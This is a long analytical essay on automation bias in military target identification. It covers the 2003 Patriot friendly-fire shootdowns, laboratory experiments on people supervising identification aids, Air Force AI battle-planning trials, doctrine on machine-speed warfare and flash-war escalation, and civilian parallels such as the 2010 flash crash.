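The tactical director, the officer running the battle at the command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the computer had already chosen its target. Only a launcher was missing, so the first one to become available fired.

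In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have prepared the launchers and left the decision to fire for later. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. Commanders had introduced the standby rule as an extra check, but because of it, the order to prepare the launchers caused them to fire.

Pressing one tab would have brought up more data on the track, including whether it was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. According to Riggs's sources in the Army, the interceptors launched before anyone had looked at that data. The screens then showed that the target had been destroyed, and the soldiers celebrated.

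The other F/A-18 survived. About 160 kilometres to the south, another battery's screen changed the aircraft's label from unknown to ballistic missile, and the crew received orders to launch. They were farther from the supposed threat and had more time, so the officers examined the flight data first and held their fire. This is the closest thing in the war to a controlled comparison, because the type of aircraft, the night and the computer's error were the same, but this crew had time to check. But the comparison relies on Riggs's unnamed sources.

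The following day, the screens of the battery near Karbala showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with its battalion and had the authority to shoot, but its officers did not fire because they no longer trusted the system. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. If they had been missiles, the battery would have let all fifteen through.

### Four accounts of one shot

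The published accounts disagree about what happened to White, and none of the battalion's data recorders was working that night, according to Riggs.

| | Central Command, in the Washington Post | CNA | Hawley |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Patriot was tracking | White's aircraft, mistaken for a missile | White's aircraft, mistaken for a missile | Nothing: interference had created a false track |
| The order | Launch two missiles | Switch the launchers to "operate" | Bring the launchers to "ready" |
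| Blame | No disciplinary action | The operator did not examine the track first | An Army board recommended a reprimand, which was undeserved |

Riggs agrees with CNA and Hawley about the order, writing that it "cocked the gun" for an automatic launch. Central Command's summary may have described the order by its result. The accounts of the reprimand are also compatible if a senior commander rejected the board's recommendation.

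The disagreement over the track is more important. Hawley thinks the interceptor flew towards a missile that did not exist. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that destroys its target by hitting it and switches on its own seeker for the final approach. The seeker found no missile but did find White's aircraft, which was nearby. The Army's history of the war gives his account some support. According to the Arms Control Association, it says that interference among the coalition's many radars and radios could have contributed to the loss.

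If Central Command and CNA are right, checking the speed would probably have saved White, because his aircraft was much slower than the Iraqi missiles, which flew at up to three times the speed of sound. If Hawley is right, the false track might have shown a missile's speed, and the crew could have checked it and still fired. The radar aircraft's report that two F/A-18s were friendly might not have helped either, because it gave no reason to doubt that a missile was also in the air.

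The crew would then have needed evidence that the interference could not affect, such as whether a satellite had detected a launch. Douglas lists the failure to receive early warning of missile launches over the data links among the war's problems.

### Two errors in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's performance against missiles a "substantial success", but found three shortcomings behind the friendly-fire incidents. The first was the Mode 4 identification system, which had failed in training exercises. The Board was puzzled that these failures had never led to a proper fix. The second was poor data sharing, which left batteries isolated even from their own battalions. The third was the Army's practice of running Patriot largely automatically, with crews who trusted the software. The Board thought this suitable for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were only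 nine missile engagements in 30 days, among about 41,000 coalition flights.

Those figures give two very different error rates. Two false engagements in 41,000 flights is a rate of about 0.005%. But Patriot made only 11 engagements, so 18% of them were against friendly aircraft.

Both figures are correct, but they answer different questions. A pilot wants to know how likely Patriot is to shoot at him. A soldier about to approve a shot wants to know how likely the target is to be an enemy. If there are *F* friendly flights, each with a probability *q* of a false engagement, and *E* engagements of real missiles, the share of engagements that are wrong is

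*Fq* / (*Fq* + *E*)

In 2003, *Fq* was 2 and *E* was 9. The table shows what happens if only the number of missiles changes.

| Real missiles engaged | False engagements | Share of engagements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 90 | 2 | 2.2% |
| 900 | 2 | 0.2% |

The radar, software and crews are the same in every row. An officer would find Patriot excellent if he judged it by the last row, but would ask why it repeatedly fired on friendly aircraft if he judged it by the first.

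The last row is probably too favourable, because a war with 900 missiles would produce more than two errors. More radars and interceptors would be in use at once, and crews would have less time for each track. Two events are also too few to measure a rate precisely. If false engagements happen independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 5,700 flights to one in 170,000.

Automatic mode can be the right choice even when a high share of its engagements are wrong, depending on how many people a slower procedure would save and how many it would kill. Suppose that having a person check every missile track would have prevented both shootdowns, saving three lives, but would have let one real missile in ten through. With nine missiles, an average of 0.9 would get through, so checking would save lives overall if each missile that got through killed fewer than 3.3 people on average.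 With 900 missiles, 90 would get through, and checking would save lives overall only if those 90 killed fewer than three people in total.

So automatic mode is easy to defend in a heavy attack, even though it makes the same mistakes. In 2003 the choice was closer than it looks from the 18% alone. The first missile that Patriot shot down was heading for a base with about 4,000 soldiers, and commanders feared chemical warheads. But if checking had let through only one missile in a hundred, it would have broken even at 33 deaths per missed missile. The crew that spared the second F/A-18 was at a place where it had time to check, and it lost nothing by doing so.

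The number of flights also understates how often Patriot had to identify aircraft correctly. A single flight could cross the areas of several batteries on the way out and again on the way back, and each radar updated its tracks continually. If each of the 60 units had observed each flight once, they would have made 2.46 million observations, and two errors would be a rate of one in 1.23 million. The true number of observations is unknown, since many flights never came near most of the batteries.

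But these observations are not independent, because the Tornado's transponder would probably have been silent for every battery it passed. The rate per flight is more useful to a pilot. One who flew 30 missions at the average risk had about a 1 in 700 chance of being the target of a Patriot missile.

The two false engagements also don't measure the computer's own error rate. If Riggs is right about the hundreds of false missile tracks, crews and commanders ignored nearly all of them. A system that fired at every track it labelled a missile might have shot down many more aircraft, although nobody has published how many of the false tracks it would have fired at.

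Errors this rare are almost impossible to measure in a trial. To show with 95% confidence that a new version makes fewer than one false engagement in 20,500 flights, the Army would have to track about 61,400 friendly flights without a false engagement. That is one and a half times as many as flew in the whole war. Smaller trials can still reveal the kinds of error that occur. Years before Patriot shot down the Tornado, trials had shown that it misclassified tracks.

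### Crews trained to trust it

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley led the study. His team read the official inquiries, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

They found that the designers had automated more and more of the work over 25 years and left the soldiers with whatever tasks the computer could not handle. Nobody had worked out exactly what those tasks were, or whether people could do them. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the known classification errors but never tested the assumption.

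Training made crews less likely to be able to catch a mistaken identification. They practised fixed drills until they could do them quickly, and the Army's own board of inquiry said that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The Army also often put inexperienced soldiers in the most important positions. Douglas adds that soldiers knew very little about the settings loaded into Patriot at the start, or how these affected the battle. A soldier who does not know how broad the criteria for an anti-radiation missile are has little reason to doubt a symbol that identifies an object as one.

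Hawley describes the result as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The shootdowns are only weak evidence that people in general have this tendency, because the Army had told these crews to trust the system. Vane's description of boredom also fits the crews poorly, since Riggs's sources say that the soldiers near Karbala were on high alert. A frightened crew expecting a chemical attack may need more help doubting what it sees than staying awake.

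Hawley had warned the Army in 1992, so he had an interest in an explanation that proved him right. But the Defense Science Board, working separately, also recommended giving operators more control and training them on confusing situations that included surprises.

### Tighter permission to fire

After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, began requiring the batteries to get specific permission for every shot, even in self-defence. This gave someone with a wider view of the sky a chance to object, and would have prevented the shot at the Tornado if the Air Force controllers had recognised the aircraft.

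Requiring Air Force approval for each shot also left crews less time to respond. The Army's history estimated that they had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage a FROG-7, a short-range Iraqi rocket, so they had to request approval and get an answer in the time left after they had a track. Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot did not launch again during the war, and luckily there were no more missiles for it to stop, so nobody found out how many would have got through. In 2017 the Air Force still held the authority for every Patriot shot.

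Other proposed changes would improve the evidence for identifying aircraft without delaying the decision to fire. The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft answer an IFF challenge after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every way the transponder could fail. The Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft.

The argument over speed continued in Washington. SpaceNews quoted Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, who thought that giving operators more say would not add much time. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, hoped the shootdowns would not slow future operations and argued that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives.

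The Army changed the software and began teaching crews to question Patriot's classifications. It no longer thought two people in a van could manage the battle, so it also tried out a fire coordination centre, a larger command post modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. The Army had to test, among other things, whether the larger team could decide quickly enough.

The 2006 test went badly. Crews completed their training without reaching the required standard, and during the test they dropped tracks, lost their network connections and shot down simulated friends in much the same ways as in Iraq. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new version demanded more of its operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. Hawley's team still came under heavy pressure to support the new version's release, with a promise to fix the problems later. Ten years later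 he wrote that training was still not much longer, and that crews in tests still made these mistakes when events did not follow the script.

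## Experiments on people supervising machines that identify targets, 2003 to 2026

The US Army never tested whether Patriot crews could catch the system's classification errors, but psychologists and engineers have run similar tests on students, soldiers, pilots and the general public. In most of their experiments, a machine gives a person advice about a target, the person accepts or rejects the advice, and the experimenter knows the right answer.

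Researchers look for automation bias and for the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which an operator rejects good advice. An experiment has to measure both, because an operator who rejects all advice never shows automation bias.

### Soldiers with an imperfect aid

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry* (2003) describes an experiment that Timothy Kogler of the Army Research Laboratory ran at a Maryland firing range in the autumn of 2002. Twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition at targets that popped up for three or four seconds. In each run, ten targets had enemy camouflage and five had the soldiers' own. Tinted goggles made the patterns harder to see. In some runs, the soldiers could press a switch on the rifle to interrogate the target and hear either "friend" or "unknown" through a headset.

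With an aid that recognised every friend, the soldiers shot none of the 180 friendly targets. With no aid and the darkest goggles, they shot 68% of friendly targets. Kogler also tried an aid that recognised only 60% of friends, and told the soldiers so. It clearly reduced friendly fire only with the darkest goggles, and even then the soldiers shot more friends than with the perfect aid. They reported relying mostly on their eyes when they could see well and mostly on the aid when they could not, which is when they were least able to check it.

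An interrogation took 1.9 seconds, but the aid barely changed how quickly the soldiers fired. They fired their first shot at an enemy after 3.3 seconds on average with the aid and 3.4 without it. They missed about one enemy in ten either way. A good aid can therefore prevent false engagements without causing more missed threats, even when a person has only a few seconds to decide.

Kogler called the weaker aid 60% reliable, but it gave the right answer for 13 of the 15 targets, since every enemy was correctly "unknown". What "unknown" meant also depended on the mix of targets. If there are *N* friends for every enemy and the aid recognises a share *r* of the friends, the probability that an "unknown" is an enemy is

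1 / (1 + *N*(1 − *r*))

On the range, *N* was 0.5 friends per enemy and *r* was 0.6, so a target marked "unknown" had an 83% chance of being an enemy. With the 4,000 friends per enemy of the 2003 war, the same aid gives a chance of 0.06%. A soldier who learned on this range to shoot at "unknown" targets would have learned a habit that was very dangerous in Iraq.

In 2009, Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands tested whether it helps to tell people how reliable an identification aid's "unknown" response is. Their 24 participants used a simulated rifle-mounted aid whose reliability changed during the experiment, and only half were told how reliable it was. Those who were told adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately. Participants who trusted the aid more relied on it more, but their beliefs about its reliability did not predict their reliance. The experimenters recommended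 telling users the aid's reliability, which is harder in a war than on a range because nobody in a war knows *N* or *r* very well.

### Trust before and after a mistake

In an experiment published in 2001, Mary Dzindolet, a psychologist at Cameron University in Oklahoma, and her colleagues showed students slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army base. The students had to decide whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier, with advice from a computer that was right 60%, 75% or 100% of the time. They more often relied on the computer too much than too little, and the computer's accuracy made surprisingly little difference to them.

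Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) found in *The role of trust in automation reliance* that students expected an automated aid to be good, but after watching it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one. When the experimenters explained why the aid might err, the students trusted and used it more, but they did so even when it did not deserve their trust, so the explanation had not taught them to tell good advice from bad.

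False alarms are a particular problem when most aircraft are friendly. With 4,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy, an aid that wrongly flags 1% of the friendly ones gives about 40 false alarms per enemy aircraft. In a 2007 laboratory experiment, Stephen Dixon and his colleagues compared aids that gave false alarms with aids that missed events. False alarms hurt performance at least as much as misses did. They made people respond less readily when the alarm sounded and trust the aid less when it was silent.

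An aid's reputation also affects whether people accept its errors. Randall Spain and James Bliss gave participants a target-detection aid and described it to some of them as an expert. According to Old Dominion University's *Automation Trust Research Nets Winning Paper for Spain, Bliss* (2009), participants were more likely to confirm false targets that came from the "expert". Patriot crews had heard for years that their system was excellent, a much stronger endorsement than the one given in the experiment.

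Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, cites earlier reviews that estimated that an aid does more harm than good when its reliability falls below about 70%. Monfort doubted that the figure applied directly to identifying vehicles, because the reviews had averaged many different tasks. The threshold is also hard to apply because reliability can be counted in more than one way. Kogler's "60%" aid, for example, was correct for 87% of the targets on his range.

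### Faster decisions about missiles

In the early 2000s the US Navy was developing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that an operator could redirect in flight. The designers had to decide whether the computer should recommend which missile to send to a new target. This step comes after identification, but it raises the same question of whether a person will notice bad advice.

For *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain trained 64 University of Virginia students for an hour and a half and gave each of them two problems on paper. For one problem, the students saw only a table of missiles and targets. For the other, they also saw symbols showing how the computer ranked three possible missiles. Half of the students received intelligence that the ranking did not take into account and that made the computer's first choice wrong.

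The students decided significantly faster with the ranking, whether it was right or wrong, but they were not significantly more accurate. Those who saw a wrong ranking made more errors than those who saw a right one. The evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks, because the experimenters compared two different groups with a statistical test designed for pairs of answers from the same people. The students with the wrong ranking also had an extra piece of information to consider, so their problem may have been harder.

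Cummings and Guerlain removed the ranking from the next prototype. They kept the automation that found every missile able to reach the target, because a person would struggle to search 128 missiles by hand. The operator would choose among those missiles without a recommendation.

Shorter deadlines probably make people rely more on computers. Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues tested this with a simulated missile-planning task in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. Participants used the automation more often under time pressure, but their problem-solving strategies did not change to a statistically significant degree.

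### Seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft

The largest experiment on identification, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), surveyed about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

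Participants had ten seconds to give a first answer in the easier rounds and seven in the harder ones. They changed that answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. With AI advice, they changed it about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds than in the easier ones. The harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so this difference does not show the effect of the shorter time limit alone.

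People who knew a little about AI switched an estimated 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those who knew nothing and 16% for those who knew a lot. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people with a little knowledge, but switching is not necessarily a mistake. Participants identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, barely better than chance. Anyone who was guessing had good reason to listen to an AI described as having "undergone extensive testing", although the experimenters had in fact chosen at random whether its advice was right.

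In May 2025, researchers repeated the experiment at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where participants could have checked the answer themselves, the cadets changed their answers to follow wrong AI advice 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the comparison group. These figures are adjusted for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

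Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in roughly 45% of rounds. That figure is probably a poor measure of distrust, because "rejecting" correct advice seems to include rounds in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The figure is based on a number of rounds close to the total for all the easier rounds with AI advice, and only about half of those had correct advice.

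The same counts give a rough estimate of how often each group ended up with the right answer, assuming that their first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds. Those answers were probably less accurate, since the practice rounds had no time limit.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 52% | 77% |
| Right in the end, after wrong AI advice | 34% | 69% |
| Right in the end, after correct AI advice | 62% | 88% |

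When the AI gave wrong advice, the cadets were ahead by 35 percentage points. About 25 of those points came from recognising aircraft better and only 10 from resisting the AI. For someone who has to catch a machine's errors, knowing what the target looks like may matter more than having the right attitude to machines.

A person with a veto also stops some correct shots. Suppose a share *w* of the machine's proposed shots are wrong, and the person stops a share *c* of the wrong ones and *v* of the right ones. With *F* deaths for each false engagement and *M* for each missed threat, as before, the veto saves lives on average if

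*wcF* > (1 − *w*)*vM*

For the cadets, *c* is about 0.69 and *v* about 0.12. If a machine proposed 1,000 shots and 10 were wrong, they would stop about 7 of the wrong ones and 119 of the right ones. Given Patriot's 2003 record of 2 wrong shots and 9 right ones, they would stop an average of 1.4 wrong ones and 1.1 right ones. A supervisor has to be more discerning to do any good when the machine is more accurate. Real crews would have different values of *c* and *v*, and a test of them would need to measure both.

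### Rare mistakes and sudden takeovers

The participants in these experiments made a decision every few seconds, but the crew of a reliable weapon may wait months for it to make a mistake. People are bad at watching for rare events. Norman Mackworth showed this in the 1940s with a test based on the work of wartime radar operators. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial and reported its occasional double jumps. Within half an hour they were missing noticeably more of the jumps.

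People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even in a short search. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures resembling airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. When tools were rare, the volunteers learned to stop searching sooner because there was almost never one to find.

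A habit of firing can cause friendly fire. In a simulated small-arms task, thirteen university students had to shoot most targets and hold fire on a few, and they often could not stop themselves in time. A person who approves nearly every shot a machine proposes could develop the same reflex.

The errors of a reliable machine are harder to catch. In a 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues, volunteers supervised an automated engine monitor while doing two other tasks. Those whose monitor had a constant level of reliability detected about a third of its failures, while those whose monitor alternated between good and bad periods detected about four-fifths. To keep a missile crew alert, an instructor can put more failures into a simulator than the crew would meet in service, without making the real system less reliable.

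A machine can also mislead people by failing to point something out. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students accurate gauges, and gave some of the students a computer that pointed out important readings. When the computer failed to mention a reading, the students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without a computer. The West Point experiment could not detect this kind of error, because its participants always received advice before they could reconsider.

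A person who notices that the machine has failed still has to take over. If they have only been watching, they may have to work out from the beginning which tracks are doubtful and what has already been ruled out, which they would know if they had been making the decisions. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with volunteers who used an expert system for a navigation task. After it failed, those who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide than those who had been working manually.

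Extra seconds help a supervisor take over from the machine only if there are enough of them to regain an understanding of the situation. In the earlier 8-second missile example, a supervisor who takes three seconds to realise that something is wrong has five left for everything else.

### Machine battle plans in the DASH trials

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Crews worked with and without new AI tools, which most of the development teams had built in about two weeks.

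In the second trial, the task was to choose the best available weapon for a target that somebody had already identified. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, with about the same accuracy. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to review the options for a single target, so in practice the software would have to select which ones the officer saw.

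In the third trial, the tools drew up whole plans of action, such as a route for a bomber with refuelling and support. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that the tools took less than a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for people, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were workable, compared with 48% of people's.

The gain in speed is large enough to be credible even if many of the details are in doubt. The comparison of quality is less fair because it compares the best machine with typical human performance, and Henley does not explain who judged the plans or how many there were. The simulation did not fully include weather, so staff added its effects by hand. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted the results with other recent Air Force tests, in which experimental planning algorithms had made subtle errors.

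Even with a 97% success rate, a list of 30 plans has a 60% chance of containing at least one unworkable plan for a person to find, if the errors are independent. An operator in the third trial, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point. Using the tools this way is sensible when the crew has several minutes to improve a plan. Neither trial tested whether AI can tell an airliner from a fighter.

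### Remedies that worked and remedies that did not

A better aid produced the biggest improvement in these experiments. When Kogler's aid recognised every friend, the soldiers stopped shooting friends. Better instructions to the user had smaller and less consistent effects.

Showing people the reasons behind a recommendation seems to help. In an experiment on automated advice, people who were shown more of the reasons accepted good advice and rejected bad advice more accurately, and made correct decisions faster. Showing how confident the computer was in each recommendation had no overall benefit. When its confidence was low, people rejected more advice, both right and wrong, and took longer to decide.

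*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), an experiment from the University of Western Australia, tested feedback designed to correct people's level of trust in automation. The feedback did not make them use the automation more accurately or add to the benefit of seeing the reasons for its advice.

Experienced operators may be better at rejecting a machine's bad recommendations. Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008), in *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*, studied 60 simulated command teams, each with one person and two software agents. Teams with experienced operators accepted significantly fewer bad recommendations. The West Point cadets' results are consistent with this, but the cadets weren't randomly assigned to attend. They were also more likely than the public to study science or engineering, knew more about AI, and took the test three years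 later. Their training may explain their results, but the experiment can't establish that.

### From volunteers to trained crews

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) point out in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias also affects highly trained users such as pilots. In a 1998 simulator experiment by Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, airline pilots received a false automated warning of an engine fire while their other instruments showed a healthy engine. Nearly all of them shut the engine down. About two-thirds later remembered another sign of fire that the simulator had never shown, much as the crew of *Vincennes* remembered a descent that had not happened.

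Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested how pilots handled ice building up on an aircraft, with and without an aid that recommended what to do. Correct advice improved the pilots' performance compared with no advice, and wrong advice worsened it. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that, unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should display the state of the aircraft and leave the choice of action to the pilot. This is close to what the Navy's TADMUS researchers did with their plots of height over time, but it assumes that the pilot has time to choose.

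Professional operators can also react differently from students. In an Army experiment with 22 drone operators, researchers tried to create high and low trust by varying the reliability of a target-identification system. The difference in trust was smaller than they expected, and the effects seemed to depend on how tired the operators were. An hour-long midday experiment with students is unlikely to reveal this influence of fatigue.

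Some of the differences probably make laboratory results too pessimistic. A crew has months of training, several people to consult and a much stronger reason to care about the answer than the cadets, who earned a bonus worth 0.1% of their course marks. Other differences make the results too optimistic. The participants knew that they were in an experiment, met difficult targets far more often than a crew would, and had no commander ordering them to trust the machine.

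The easier rounds of the aircraft experiment also gave participants enough evidence to see that the AI was wrong, if they looked carefully at the wings and tail. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such evidence on the screen, so being good at resisting bad advice would have helped them only if it had made them wait. The *Vincennes* case was more like the experiment, because the displays showed the airliner's correct altitude. Aegis had not identified the airliner as civilian, although Kahn and colleagues describe the crew as rejecting a correct identification by the system.

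## Military doctrine on speed, its critics, and the rules for automatic fire, 2010 to 2026

In 2017 John Allen and Amir Husain gave the name "hyperwar" to a war like the one Adams had forecast. Allen was a retired Marine general who had commanded the allied forces in Afghanistan, and Husain had founded an artificial-intelligence company. Their article "On Hyperwar", in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*, described fighting in which people make almost none of the decisions. Machines would detect, decide and respond in fractions of a second, and the side that had automated more of the process would have the advantage.

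### From forecast to plan

Allen and Husain used a scheme by John Boyd, an American fighter pilot, who divided a fight into four repeating steps: observe, orient (work out what the observations mean), decide and act. A pilot who completes them faster than his opponent keeps changing the situation before the other can respond. In a hyperwar, machines would carry out all four steps. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, expected machines to speed up the other three steps but wanted a person to keep control of the decision, because it takes judgment and experience. Human control of the decision may protect less than it seems to. When a Patriot crew shot down the Tornado in 2003, the computer had already misidentified the aircraft in the second step, and the person who decided had little other information.

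Chinese officers were making arguments similar to Adams's. In 2016 Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College described a battlefield "singularity", the point at which the human brain can no longer keep up with a battle and commanders have to hand most decisions to intelligent machines. His article was one officer's view and not a statement of policy. Elsa Kania, an American analyst, made the idea known to English-speaking readers the following year.

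In 2016 Robert Work, the US deputy defense secretary, said that the Pentagon would not delegate lethal authority to machines. It would let them decide only where events moved faster than people could react, as in cyber and electronic warfare. Beyond those two examples, the exception already covered Phalanx, which had been able to fire without human approval since 1980. Work also worried about an enemy "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are".

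The Pentagon later shortened Boyd's four steps to "sense, make sense and act" in Joint All-Domain Command and Control, its plan for linking the sensors and weapons of all its forces. It aimed to automate the sorting and sharing of data to help commanders decide sooner.

In the autumn of 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. It is supposed to start work by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes its mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange". This mission is closer to Adams's point about numbers than to his point about reaction time, since a large force of cheap drones can be useful even if a person approves every shot. When officials talk about speed,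 they also often mean the speed of buying weapons. When Hegseth issued a directive on defence against drones, a spokesperson for the task force said that it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

The Golden Dome missile shield, which President Trump ordered in January 2025, has much less time to act. His order called for interceptors in orbit that could hit missiles while their engines were still burning, as some of Reagan's advisers had wanted in the 1980s. It listed what to build but did not settle whether a person would have to authorise each shot.

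Suppose that a missile's engines burn for 180 seconds and the satellites need 45 seconds to confirm the launch and estimate its path. An interceptor 500 kilometres away that averages 5 kilometres per second needs another 100 seconds, leaving 35 seconds to decide whether to fire. An interceptor 250 kilometres away would leave 85 seconds. But keeping one that close to every launch site would take roughly four times as many interceptor satellites, because each would cover a quarter of the area. A larger budget could therefore reduce such a shield's reliance on automatic fire.

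A rocket rising from an enemy missile field is hard to confuse with an airliner, but it could be a test or a satellite launch. Shooting down such a rocket would usually kill nobody, so the earlier break-even formula would justify firing on very weak evidence. The formula is flawed because it counts only the people the shot itself would kill, and destroying another nuclear power's rocket by mistake could start a war.

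### How one false signal could start a battle

Scharre calls the fastest version of this danger a "flash war". Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, examined it in the journal *Survival* in 2017. They worried about two hostile forces facing each other at close range during a crisis, both with weapons that can fire automatically. One system might misidentify a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame and fire back when no attack had happened.

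Once a system has fired at a glint it mistook for an attack, the fighting can continue without a second mistake. The other side's system detects a real shot, correctly classifies it as an attack, and fires at the launcher. The first system then detects a real attack, which seems to confirm the false one. Better sensors would not stop the exchange at this point, because both systems are identifying their targets correctly. Someone would have to notice that the fight began with a glint and persuade the other side of it.

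Whether the exchange grows depends on *r*, the average number of shots each shot provokes. If *r* is less than 1, the exchange dies out after an average of 1/(1 − *r*) shots, which is 2 when *r* is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. If *r* is more than 1, each round tends to be larger than the one before. The table shows the average number of shots in the latest round after 30 seconds, which might be how long people need to understand what is happening and stop it.

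| Shots that each shot provokes | Rounds of 10 seconds | Rounds of 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| 1.5 | 3.4 | 438 |

Faster machines end an exchange sooner if it is already dying out. They are dangerous when *r* is above 1, because the exchange then grows large before people can step in.

*r* depends largely on what the weapons may fire at. Two ships with Phalanx guns have an *r* close to zero, since each gun fires only at objects about to hit its own ship, and those shots do not threaten the other ship. A system that automatically attacks the launcher, or fires at any aircraft that comes close, has a higher *r*. No one can measure *r* before a war, because each side keeps its programs secret.

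An automatic system can also lead people to escalate. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* (Klare, 2019) describes a swarm of drones hunting a submarine that carries nuclear missiles. The captain might launch the missiles for fear of losing them, even if the drones had no orders to attack.

Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who later ran the aircraft-identification surveys, argued in 2019 that speed could be destabilising before anyone fired, because a government that expects to lose a fast war in its opening minutes has a reason to strike first. But he expected some restraint, because commanders do not want weapons they cannot control.

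No known war has started this way, and a real exchange may be slower than the name "flash war" suggests, partly because missiles take time to arrive and launchers run out of them. People can also escalate by mistake without computers. The risk is still a good reason to let automatic weapons shoot at incoming missiles but not at whoever seems to have launched them.

### A market crash and an antivirus update

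Scharre took the name "flash war" from the American stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to the market regulators' report that September, an investment firm's program had begun selling 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the investment firm's program sold faster.

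In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The exchange's computer then halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. The Dow Jones index had fallen by about 9% from the previous day's close, and it regained most of the loss within about 20 minutes. Some shares had briefly sold for a cent, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Regulators later introduced automatic pauses for individual shares.

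As in the 1987 crash, programs reacted to one another and produced a result that none of their owners wanted. The trades were real and the programs recorded them correctly, much as both weapon systems correctly detect real shots after the glint. Deception may also have been involved. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, later pleaded guilty to spoofing, or placing large orders that he intended to cancel, though economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

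The comparison does not extend to the remedy. An exchange can halt every trader at once, because they all trade through its computers, and it can cancel the worst trades afterwards. Nobody has that power over two armies. Waiting five seconds also does a trader little harm, whereas a ship that stops firing for that long may be hit. Two governments could agree in advance on limits for their automatic weapons, but each would have to trust the other to keep to them in a crisis.

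Two weeks before the crash, on 21 April, the antivirus company McAfee had sent its customers a faulty update. The new version mistook svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs to run, for a virus and removed it from computers running a common version of Windows XP. Many of them lost their network connection or restarted over and over. Some hospitals in Rhode Island turned away emergency patients without serious injuries. McAfee withdrew the update within hours, but technicians had to repair many computers by hand because the machines could no longer download a correction.

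McAfee admitted that it had not tested the update on the combination of programs that failed. Antivirus companies have reason to hurry, since new viruses spread quickly and a late update leaves customers unprotected. Air defenders face the same trade-off between missed threats and false engagements.

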